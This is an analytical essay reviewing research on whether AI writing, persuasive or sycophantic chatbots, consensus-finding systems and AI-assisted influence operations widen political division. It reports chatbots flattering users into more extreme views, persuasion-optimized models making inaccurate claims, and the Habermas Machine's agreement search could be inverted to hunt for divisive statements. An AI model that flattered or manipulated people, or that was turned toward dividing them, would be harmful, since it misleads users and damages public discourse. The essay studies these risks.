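On LinkedIn, posts written with AI get slightly more engagement, and this has little to do with politics. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, examined 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026. A detection program scored each post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI seemed to have written or edited it. The researchers then compared posts by the same author, so that a famous author's large following wouldn't distort the result.

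Each 0.1 increase in the AI score was associated with 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments. For a post that would otherwise get 70, an increase from 0.4 to 0.6 would correspond to about two more. Greater length accounted for 60 per cent of the association, fewer links for 34 per cent, and explicit requests to comment, share or follow for about 5 per cent.

The fifth of LinkedIn authors who used AI most wrote about politics in 1.6 per cent of their posts, compared with 5.9 per cent for the fifth who used it least. The study can't show that AI caused the extra engagement, since people may both take more care and use AI when they want a post to do well. Wu and colleagues didn't measure division either. But if engagement on LinkedIn depended heavily on political hostility, it would be odd for AI-assisted posts to succeed there. Employers and clients can see what the site's users post, which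 probably discourages them from fighting.

Political discussion on Reddit is a better place to look for division. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied about 6.9 million posts and comments in r/politics, the site's largest political forum, from around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. To allow for the time of year, they compared the change after that date with the change at the same point one year earlier:

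estimated effect = (after − before, 2022–23) − (after − before, 2021–22)

The researchers scored each comment's political slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress tend to use, such as "gun violence" and "illegal immigrants". After ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning users became about 0.003 more liberal, and those by conservative-leaning users became more conservative by about the same amount. Because most scores are close to zero, the researchers calculate that even this tiny shift would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its side.

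Meanwhile, the comments became slightly less hostile and toxic. Hostility scores, which averaged 0.504, fell by about 0.004, and toxicity scores, which averaged 0.173, fell by about 0.002. If ChatGPT was responsible, it moved the two sides' arguments further apart while making their tone milder. Ideological and affective polarization can therefore change in opposite directions, at least in what people write. The researchers stress that they measured comments, and that people's beliefs and feelings may not have changed.

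Wang and colleagues think the shift happened because AI-assisted replies tend to agree with the post they answer. A liberal who replies to another liberal with ChatGPT's help sounds more liberal, and one who replies to a conservative sounds more moderate, but the first effect was larger. If this explanation is right, the shift didn't require anyone to train ChatGPT to win attention on Reddit.

The evidence for that explanation is weak because the researchers had to guess which comments involved AI. They treated the 30 per cent of comments that looked least human as AI-assisted. Their detection program put the average probability that a comment was human at only 28.6 per cent, although three of the four three-month periods in the data came before ChatGPT existed.

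Longer comments may also explain some of the shift in slant. A comment with no partisan phrases gets a neutral score, and a longer comment has more room for such phrases. The shift was largest among people who seldom commented, and their comments became longer after ChatGPT's release.

A congressional election also took place on 8 November 2022, but the comparison year had none. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates, including one around the election, and found no similar shift in slant, which makes the election a less likely cause of the ideological change. People may still have become less hostile after the campaign ended, so ChatGPT may not account for all of the drop in hostility.

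### When attention and division go together

Whether a reward for attention favours divisive messages depends on which reactions count and who sees the message. Suppose the village has 100 anglers and 100 swimmers, and a model can post one of three notices:

| Notice | Likes from anglers | Likes from swimmers | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Swimmers should pay for new fish" | 45 | 0 | 40 |
| "The lake is open until nine tonight" | 30 | 30 | 2 |
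| "Paint the boathouse purple" | 20 | 20 | 50 |

If the reward is total likes, the notice about opening hours scores highest, with 60. If the reward is replies, the notice about the purple boathouse scores highest, with 50, because anglers and swimmers each argue about it among themselves. The demand for fish money is the only notice that sets anglers against swimmers, and it doesn't score highest under either reward.

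The demand for fish money wins, with 45 likes to 30 and 20, if the website shows notices only to anglers and counts their likes. A feed that learns what each user enjoys can produce this situation without anyone planning it, because it stops showing the notice to swimmers once they ignore it. Their disapproval then no longer lowers the model's reward. The demand would also win under the reply rule if nobody cared about the boathouse. So a reward for attention is most likely to favour division when each group sees different posts, or when angry reactions count as much as friendly ones and conflict between the groups provokes more reactions than anything else does.

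Real sites sometimes meet these conditions. In early 2023, Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more tweets hostile to the other party than a chronological feed did. But in the 2024 experiment on X that moved hostile posts up and down in people's feeds, those posts got no more engagement than milder political ones. Training a model on the engagement in that experiment would have rewarded it for writing about politics, but not clearly for being hostile.

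A model may also learn easier ways to earn the reward than writing about social groups. If long posts and requests for comments attract reactions, as they seem to on LinkedIn, training can favour those first.

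## Language models rewarded for persuasion or for agreement

Premise 5 also covers models trained to persuade. Such a model succeeds when people move toward the position it argues for, whether or not this widens the distance between two groups. Suppose a village has equal numbers of anglers and swimmers, and a chatbot that argues for more swimming in the village lake raises the number of swimming hours villagers would allow by one on average.

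| Who changes their mind | Hours anglers want | Hours swimmers want | Average change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before the chat) | 2 | 6 | none | 4 |
| Only anglers | 4 | 6 | +1 | 2 |
| Everyone equally | 3 | 7 | +1 | 4 |
| Only swimmers | 2 | 8 | +1 | 6 |

A reward based on the average change would be the same whether the gap shrank, stayed the same or grew. A study that reports only the average therefore can't show whether a persuasive chatbot divides people.

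The evidence on whose opinions change most is mixed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for political positions with people in the UK. The conversations moved people toward the chatbot's position by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed. People who already agree have less room to move, so this kind of persuasion should usually bring opinions closer together.

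But in an American experiment, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that people were less persuaded when a model argued against their own party. If a chatbot argues for a Democratic policy and persuades Democrats more than Republicans, the parties end up further apart. Both results can be true, because many people disagree with their own party on particular issues.

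A campaign that sends its chatbot only to people who already lean its way will tend to widen the gap between the two sides, however politely the chatbot argues.

*Polarization by Design* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why those in power might want a divided public. In its model, an elite needs majority support for whatever policy it prefers at the time, and can pay to change people's minds. Suppose a village council needs 51 votes out of 100. If 80 villagers support its current policy and it later wants the opposite one, it has to convert 31 people. If only 51 support the current policy, it has to convert two. The council therefore has a reason to keep opinion near an even split, and cheaper persuasion lets it reach that split faster. However, this is a theory about vote shares, and opinion can be evenly split without the two sides being hostile to each other.

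### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which *Science* published in 2025, are among the largest on persuasion by AI. They included 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it with a chatbot for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

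Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained. The table shows how many points several changes added to a chatbot's effect on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open models | +2.3 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | +2.3 |
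| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 |

Selecting replies is the closest test of what happens when someone optimizes a model for persuasion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This made a small Llama model that anyone can download about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

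When selection made the open models more persuasive, it also made them include more factual claims in each conversation. Across the eight styles of argument the researchers tested, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Overall, 81 per cent of the chatbots' claims were accurate by the researchers' measure. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. About 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate with the combination of methods that they estimated would be most persuasive.

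The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. A chatbot that produces 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of true ones. The accuracy scores don't distinguish a false accusation against a rival group from a wrong figure about bus fares, so we can learn little about division from them.

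### Comparisons with human persuaders

Early language models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Models were more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.09, so the difference was not statistically significant.

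Results vary widely between the studies behind this average. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more favourable results for AI. People taking a quiz chatted with a persuader, either a person who could earn money by succeeding or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 46 per cent of the time with Claude and 35 per cent with a human. Claude's influence declined over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' did not. The result may not carry over to politics, because a quiz question has a right answer and seldom involves loyalty to a group.

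Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and five of their 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Newer models were more persuasive than political advertising in a direct comparison. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven models from 2025. Chatbots that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees charged to state residents raised support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. Some of this advantage may come from having more time and being able to answer objections, because the videos lasted about a minute or less and the typical conversation had seven turns.

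In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model, getting 18.7 per cent of people to switch between supporting and not supporting a policy, after adjusting for changes in the comparison group. Grok 4 was the least persuasive, at 11.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues found no general advantage from telling models to focus on facts. This helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. The best persuasive style seems to depend on the model, and a rule that worked for early 2025 models may already be out of date.

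### Is persuasive language divisive language?

Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on the chatbot's use of ten strategies, then compared the ratings with how far people's views had moved on a five-point scale. Urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition, had the strongest positive association, with each extra rating point linked to 0.38 points more movement toward the chatbot's position. Each extra rating point for arguing against what the person had said was linked to 0.33 points less movement, and each extra point for hedging to 0.12 points less. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with movement.

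These are only associations, since a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person already sounds convinced, and may argue back because the person is resisting. Still, chatbots seem to have been more persuasive when they weren't arguing with the person.

This doesn't much resemble the moral-emotional and out-group language that attracts shares on social media, possibly because rewarding a model for changing someone's mind encourages it to be civil to that person's group. A chatbot trying to persuade an angler to accept longer swimming hours gains nothing by calling anglers selfish. But a public post that calls them selfish can win applause from swimmers and angry replies from anglers, and a reward for attention may count both.

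Neither team tested hostile language directly, though. Hackenburg and colleagues found that moral reframing did worse than a plain instruction to persuade, but moral reframing presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, so it is more conciliatory than hostile. Chen and colleagues rated appeals to morals and values, but their list has no category for attacks on another group. When the models weren't instructed to concentrate on facts, they made more moral appeals, and GPT-5 was more persuasive while Claude and Grok were less so.

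The selection method also had little hostile material to choose from, because commercial chatbots seldom write it without encouragement. If all twelve drafts are polite, the winning reply will be too. A model that could write anything and was rewarded for getting existing supporters to vote or donate might learn to attack the other side.

### Effects on feelings

The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues measured opinions about policies, not feelings toward political opponents. Chen and colleagues say researchers still need to benchmark the risk of polarization. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) lists affective polarization among its measures before the conversation but not after it.

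Two other teams measured feelings after conversations with chatbots, although their chatbots weren't trying to win an argument. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans each chose a political issue and discussed it with GPT-4.1. The chatbot played a member of the person's own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The study measured affective polarization as how much warmer a person felt toward their own party than toward the other. This gap averaged 47.5 degrees before the conversations.

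Compared with people who talked to a member of their own party who agreed with them, those who talked to a member of the other party who agreed with them ended up 5.3 degrees less polarized, mostly because they felt warmer toward the other party. Those who talked to a member of their own party who disagreed with them ended up 3.1 degrees less polarized, mostly because they felt cooler toward their own party. The study had no group without a conversation, so part of these differences could arise because agreeable chats with an ally make people more partisan.

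None of the conversations detectably changed people's own positions on the issue. This matters for premise 5 because a model rewarded for changing opinions could make people like their opponents more or less without affecting its reward.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues had Democrats talk to a chatbot playing a typical Republican. These Democrats then rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29 degrees on average, compared with 17 for Democrats who had chatted about cats and dogs. In another of their experiments, people who talked to a chatbot from the other side were more willing to talk to a real opponent (67 per cent, compared with 61 per cent).

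The chatbots exaggerated partisan views. On a five-point scale of environmental concern, the Republican chatbot scored 3.1, while real Republicans averaged 3.7. It still gave Democrats a more accurate picture of Republicans, because they had imagined Republicans as even less concerned. In a dispute where people already judge the other side accurately, the same kind of exaggeration could make their picture less accurate and perhaps make them more hostile.

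These improvements in feeling mostly faded. When Lira Luttges and colleagues repeated the experiment with new participants, the difference in warmth was no longer significant after a week. Nearly all the effects that Kim and colleagues found had disappeared after a month. Changes in opinion seem to have lasted better, since more than a third of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month, but these were different experiments in different countries. The experiments also tested only attempts to reduce hostility or conversations that stayed civil, so we can't assume that the effects of insults would fade as quickly.

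### Pleasing one person or a whole group

A model can also earn approval by agreeing with people instead of changing their minds. If it has to please only one person at a time, it may widen disagreements between groups. For example, a chatbot might tell an angler that two hours of swimming is already generous and tell a swimmer that six hours is stingy.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Short conversations with chatbots that validated people's political views made those views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, so a company that trains its chatbots on users' approval has a reason to make them agreeable.

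Flattery doesn't always have this effect. Human Progress quotes the summary of an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions with advice from a flattering AI. The AI favoured considerations that supported people's initial leanings, yet on average people moved away from those leanings. The decisions covered many areas of economics and social science, so they may have involved less group loyalty than the political topics in the other experiments.

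A model that has to please people who disagree with one another faces a different task. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. A discussion works like this:

1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
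2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, the reward model, reads one person's opinion and one candidate statement at a time, and estimates how much that person would agree with the statement.
4. The system uses these estimates to predict how each person would rank the candidates, and holds a simulated election to choose a winner.
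5. It repeats this process to produce several winning statements, which the real people then rate and rank.
6. People write criticisms of the statement they ranked highest as a group. The system uses these to write revised statements, and the group votes again.

The reward model learned from people's rankings of earlier statements. It gives each statement a score for each person, and training adjusts the scores to fit this formula:

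probability that the person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is about 2.718. The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when A's score is one point higher. The same statement can score high for an angler and low for a swimmer, because the model's input includes each person's opinions as well as the statement.

### What the Habermas Machine achieved

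People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were amateurs, though they had some training and could earn a bonus. People also preferred the statements revised after criticism to the originals about two-thirds of the time.

Tessler and colleagues then checked whether the groups had become less divided. They measured agreement as the difference between the percentage of members on one side of an issue and the percentage on the other. If four of five members support a proposal and one opposes it, agreement is 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after groups used the machine, but it didn't rise when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

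Eight points is a modest change, equivalent to about 4 people in 100 moving from the smaller side to the larger one. The machine may not be necessary for it, because an exploratory analysis found similar movement when a human mediator's statement won. The result concerns positions on issues, so it doesn't show that people liked their opponents any better.

The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the initial statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, opinion shifted on several subjects, including asylum and prisons, but not on Brexit.

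These results depend on the candidate statements as well as the voting rule. Suppose three anglers and two swimmers are considering three statements, and a reward model predicts their agreement from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Each angler | Each swimmer | Average of all five | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ban swimming" | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 6 |
| "Swim before noon and fish after it" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| "Drain the lake" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

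The Habermas Machine's election compares statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other one wins. The ban would beat the compromise by three votes to two. The compromise would win if the machine instead chose the statement with the highest average agreement, or the one with the highest agreement from its least satisfied reader. In practice, the model that writes its statements was trained on ones that people rated highly, so it probably produced few candidates as one-sided as the ban.

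*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a forerunner of the machine. On questions that divided a group, the system's statement won at least some agreement from every member about 41 per cent of the time. The researchers also compared choosing statements by average agreement with choosing them by the agreement of the least satisfied member, and found no measurable difference. They suspect that statements with high average agreement already suited the dissenters fairly well.

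Others have built systems that look for statements with broad support or represent people in collective decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* lists several, but notes that there has been "relatively little empirical work" on how well such systems work. The Habermas Machine's models are also old. Tessler and colleagues found that these models outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model not specially trained for the task, and they expect that training a larger model the same way would improve the results.

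### Running the search in reverse

To find statements that people will agree on, the Habermas Machine has to predict who will disagree with the others. Anyone with those predictions could use them to look for division instead. In the table, the same estimates identify both the compromise and the ban, and only the selection rule changes. If A is the anglers' predicted agreement and S is the swimmers', the two rules are:

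- for agreement, choose the statement for which the smaller of A and S is largest
- for division, choose the statement for which |A − S| is largest

The symmetry argument is that a model that predicts agreement also predicts disagreement, as with the rating model behind Community Notes. The arithmetic is sound, but the predictions may be much less accurate when someone uses them to find disagreement instead.

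One difficulty is that the Habermas Machine had cooperative participants, who wrote an average of 65 words each about the exact question under discussion. Tessler and colleagues warn that the process depends on people contributing in good faith. Someone who wants to divide a town doesn't have such statements from every resident. They could describe typical residents to a language model instead, but GPT-4 was poor at predicting how differently Democrats and Republicans would react to a message.

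Much of the machine's success may also come from qualities that everyone likes, such as clear writing. Bakker and colleagues tested this by secretly leaving out some members' opinions when producing a statement. Those members agreed with it less, but only by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Learning what everyone likes helps a model search for agreement, but a search for division can use only what the model has learned about how people differ, which may be a small part of the total.

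The training data also weaken the argument. People rated statements that a model had written to win agreement, on questions that the researchers had checked to avoid provoking offensive comments. The reward model in the 2022 study did well on topics outside its training data, but the new statements were still attempts at consensus. Its scores for inflammatory statements would be guesses, because its training data contained very little text of that kind. A search for the largest predicted gap would also tend to pick out the reward model's worst mistakes.

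Somebody could reduce this problem by collecting ratings of divisive statements and training a new model on them. Dividing people might even be easier than finding a compromise that satisfies everyone in the group, because a divisive statement only has to offend some of them. None of these experiments compared the difficulty of the two tasks.

Low agreement is also different from hostility. Everyone would reject "Drain the lake", and nobody would fight about "I would rather fish than swim", despite its large gap. The reward model predicts whether people will endorse a statement, not whether they will be angry with a neighbour who endorses it or whether reading it will change how they feel about anyone.

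A program that predicted those things would need to learn from measured changes in feelings, which are small and hard to detect. With about 500 people per group, Kim and colleagues estimated the effect of disagreement from one's own side at 3.1 degrees, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.8. Measuring a one-degree effect with the same relative precision would take roughly 5,000 people per group, about ten times as many. Testing 1,000 messages that way, with a separate group for each, would take five million people.

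## Searching for and spreading divisive content at scale

The sixth premise is that searching for divisive messages and distributing them at scale would go beyond what people and their feeds already produce. A language model can write a million drafts for very little money, but the number of drafts matters less than one might expect. Very few organizations could test a thousand messages on millions of people, so the search would have to rely mainly on predictions.

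### What a bigger search adds

If predicted and true divisiveness both follow a bell curve, then:

expected divisiveness of the top-scoring draft = r × expected highest score among n drafts

Here r is the correlation between the predictions and the truth, and both sides of the equation are in standard deviations above the average draft. The table uses two correlations from tests of GPT-4 as a simulator. The lower one, 0.41, is the noise-corrected correlation for predicting how differently Democrats and Republicans react to a message. The higher one, 0.85, is for predicting average effects, so it is a generous guess at how well a future model might predict division.

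| Drafts | Expected highest score | Expected divisiveness, r = 0.41 | Expected divisiveness, r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 4.1 |

Going from a thousand drafts to a million raises the result by only about half, because very high values are rare on a bell curve. Suppose a notice in the village typically widens or narrows the gap between anglers and swimmers by half an hour. The notice that the weaker predictor picks from a thousand would widen the gap by about 40 minutes on average, and the one it picks from a million would widen it by about an hour.

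Improving the predictor helps much more than generating more drafts. With a correlation of 0.85, a hundred drafts are enough to find one that is 2.1 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.41, that would take more than five million drafts.

The formula also assumes that the drafts are independent of each other. A million rewordings of the demand that swimmers pay for new fish wouldn't count as a million independent drafts, because each would divide the village about as much as the others.

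### Selecting the predictor's mistakes

A draft can get the top score because it is very divisive or because the predictor overrated it, and usually both are partly true. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper on training models with imperfect rewards, describes the simplest case, in which each score is the true value plus an unrelated error. On average, the real share of the top draft's lead over the average draft is then the square of the correlation between scores and true divisiveness, which is 17 per cent for a correlation of 0.41 and 72 per cent for 0.85. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) calls this effect the most fundamental and unavoidable way in which optimizing a proxy goes wrong. In this simple case, a longer search still finds more divisive drafts, but they are much less divisive than their scores indicate.

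Predictors can also overrate particular kinds of message, so a longer search can make the result worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates exactly, for a small artificial example, the effect of keeping the highest-scoring of up to 4,096 outputs. With one flawed scoring rule, the true value rose from 0.31 to about 0.68 as the number of outputs grew, then fell toward 0.10 as the program settled on an output that the rule overrated. With another rule, which overrated an output that was already common, the true value fell from the start.

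An output whose score overstates its quality can be so rare that ordinary tests miss it. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), such an output appears only 2 per cent of the time, so the scores still correlate with quality overall. At that rate, a batch of ten drafts has less than a one-in-five chance of including one, but a batch of a thousand almost certainly would.

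This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a new scissor statement. A predictor has much less data about unfamiliar disputes than about guns, so its errors there will be larger. If it gives extreme scores to unfamiliar drafts, many of its top scores will go to ones it has badly overrated. If it gives them all middling scores, its top-ranked drafts will keep being about guns.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes an extreme case in which a predictor is exactly right about unusual items but makes large errors about items within one standard deviation of the average. As the search gets longer, the items it selects increasingly come from this ordinary group, so their true value stays within one standard deviation of the average no matter how many candidates there are.

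Testing the finalists on people would correct many of these mistakes. If the weaker predictor cut a thousand drafts to twenty and a perfectly accurate test then picked the best one, the expected result would rise from 1.3 to about 2.7 standard deviations, nearly as good as having the better predictor. But real tests are noisy. Measuring a one-degree change in feelings takes roughly 5,000 people per message, so testing twenty messages would take about 100,000.

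### Campaigns that took both sides

During the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization in St Petersburg, tried to divide Americans without a language model. Its staff ran social media accounts on which they posed as Americans. A team of 400 published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

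Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018), in *Acting the Part*, looked for the agency's accounts in tweets about police shootings and the Black Lives Matter movement. They mapped who retweeted whom and found two separate communities, as well as 29 Russian accounts with a meaningful presence in the discussion. The operators had joined both sides of an existing dispute, with some accounts posing as supporters of the movement and others as opponents.

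There is some evidence that Russia's Internet Research Agency made online conversations worse. *Measuring the effect of Russian Internet Research Agency information operations* (Gallacher and Heerdink, 2019) found that increases in the agency's activity predicted later increases in polarization in the Twitter conversation about Black Lives Matter. Reddit threads started by the agency's accounts contained more toxic language and more attacks on people's identities. When its accounts joined existing threads, the next 25 to 100 posts changed measurably. However, the operators may have picked conversations that were already becoming more hostile, and a more toxic thread doesn't prove that anyone's attitudes changed.

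Studies of attitudes have found little effect. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign and checked which posts had appeared in their timelines. In the last month of the campaign, the average timeline contained about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. Most users had far fewer Russian posts in their timelines than the average, because 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents.

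Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's votes, their positions on issues, or how far apart they thought Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton were. For 17 of the 18 outcomes on issues and perceived polarization, they ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Smaller effects could still be large for this field, since the friendlier feeds tested around the 2024 election changed affective polarization by only 0.027. Thinking the candidates are far apart is also different from disliking the other candidate's supporters.

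For *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats on Twitter twice in late 2017, a month apart. Interacting with Russian accounts had no significant effect on any of six measures, including warmth toward the other party. But only 44 people in the main analysis first interacted with such an account between the surveys, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

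The people who came across these accounts also tended to be strongly partisan already. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* warns that this makes the accounts' effects hard to estimate. It cites a working paper that found people changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after Russian accounts contacted them, but that evidence is also only correlational. So the evidence that the campaign changed attitudes is weak, but the studies couldn't have detected a small effect.

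They also did not measure the effect of the scandal. Eady and colleagues point out that a campaign can succeed through people's reactions to it, as when people lose faith in an election because they heard that foreigners interfered.

### What AI has added so far

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI affected DC Weekly, a fake American news site that was part of a Russian influence operation. The site copied articles from other outlets until September 2023, when its operators began using GPT-3 to rewrite them. Daily output was then 2.4 times as high as in the site's busier period before the change, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. The researchers also had 880 Americans read the site's articles about the war in Ukraine from either before or after the change. The newer articles were about as persuasive as the older ones, and readers found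 the site equally credible.

The operators also had the model score other outlets' articles, presumably to help choose which to rewrite. This is a crude version of the search described in the sixth premise. But some of the model's explanations accidentally ended up in the published text, and they show that it scored articles for importance, not for how strongly they would divide readers. After the change, the site wrote more about guns and crime, even allowing for its coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. Wack and colleagues can't tell whether the operators intended this.

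The mass-produced articles probably served mainly to make the site look genuine. The operation's biggest successes were a few carefully invented stories, such as a claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated the claim on social media.

AI companies have since reported many other campaigns. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a group that sold influence as a service. The group used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts promoting its clients' political views, and to make some of the decisions about how the accounts should engage with other users.

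Two campaigns from China joined existing American arguments, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). In one, people posing as Americans complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and linked to genuine news stories. The other criticized American tariffs and technology policy. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no engagement. OpenAI has a stake in both arguments, but it had no obvious reason to understate the campaigns' reach.

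A Russian campaign had slightly more success. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed research institute whose "sovereignty" index rated Russia favorably. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 institute articles it checked were copied from elsewhere. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute's site. These posts typically got few views, although the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

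In these cases, groups used AI as one tool among several. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) reports that groups were adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes groups that combined AI with ordinary websites and accounts, and sometimes used different companies' models for different tasks.

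Campaigns continued up to the American midterm elections of November 2026. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that all three countries were active online, but that it was hard to tell what effect they might have. In one case, Iranian operators used AI to refine articles and pitches, and about a dozen online news outlets published the results.

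Companies can report only the campaigns they catch, so a campaign that ran on a downloaded model and went undetected would not appear in any of these reports. The reports also provide little evidence about the strongest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and apart from one case of illicit copying, none of it involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

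### The warning about swarms

Some researchers expect AI to change these campaigns much more. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories. These accounts would work toward a common goal across several sites, with little human supervision, and adapt to people's reactions. They could also vary what they post and when, whereas older networks of fake accounts tend to be detectable because they post similar things at similar times.

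Schroeder and colleagues worry about false agreement at least as much as about division. If hundreds of accounts that seemed to belong to independent villagers praised a plan to close the lake, real villagers might conclude that most of their neighbours supported it. But a swarm could also tell anglers and swimmers different stories, each suited to its audience, making it harder for them to agree on anything.

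*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) presents these harms as conditional, depending partly on how sites rank and moderate posts. The components of such a swarm already exist, but the paper notes that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

### What holds a campaign back

Schroeder and colleagues attribute the Russian campaign's limited effect partly to its reliance on people, who are expensive and slow and can try only so many approaches. If they are right, cheap AI labour removes the main obstacle. But judging by Eady and colleagues' figures, distributing the content was probably a bigger obstacle.

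In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, about four extra hostile posts a day made people 2.5 degrees colder toward the other party. People's timelines also contained an average of four Russian posts a day in the last month of the 2016 campaign, though not all were hostile. But over the whole campaign, the least exposed 90 per cent of users received only 2 per cent of the exposure. If exposure was spread the same way in the last month, they got about one post every 11 days. Writing ten times as many posts for the same heavily exposed minority would have made little difference to anyone else.

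The main bottleneck is reaching people, and a swarm might reach more of them by joining many communities and building up followers in each. But the campaigns that companies have caught don't show this working. AI wrote the posts OpenAI found in the two Chinese campaigns, yet most of them reached hardly anyone.

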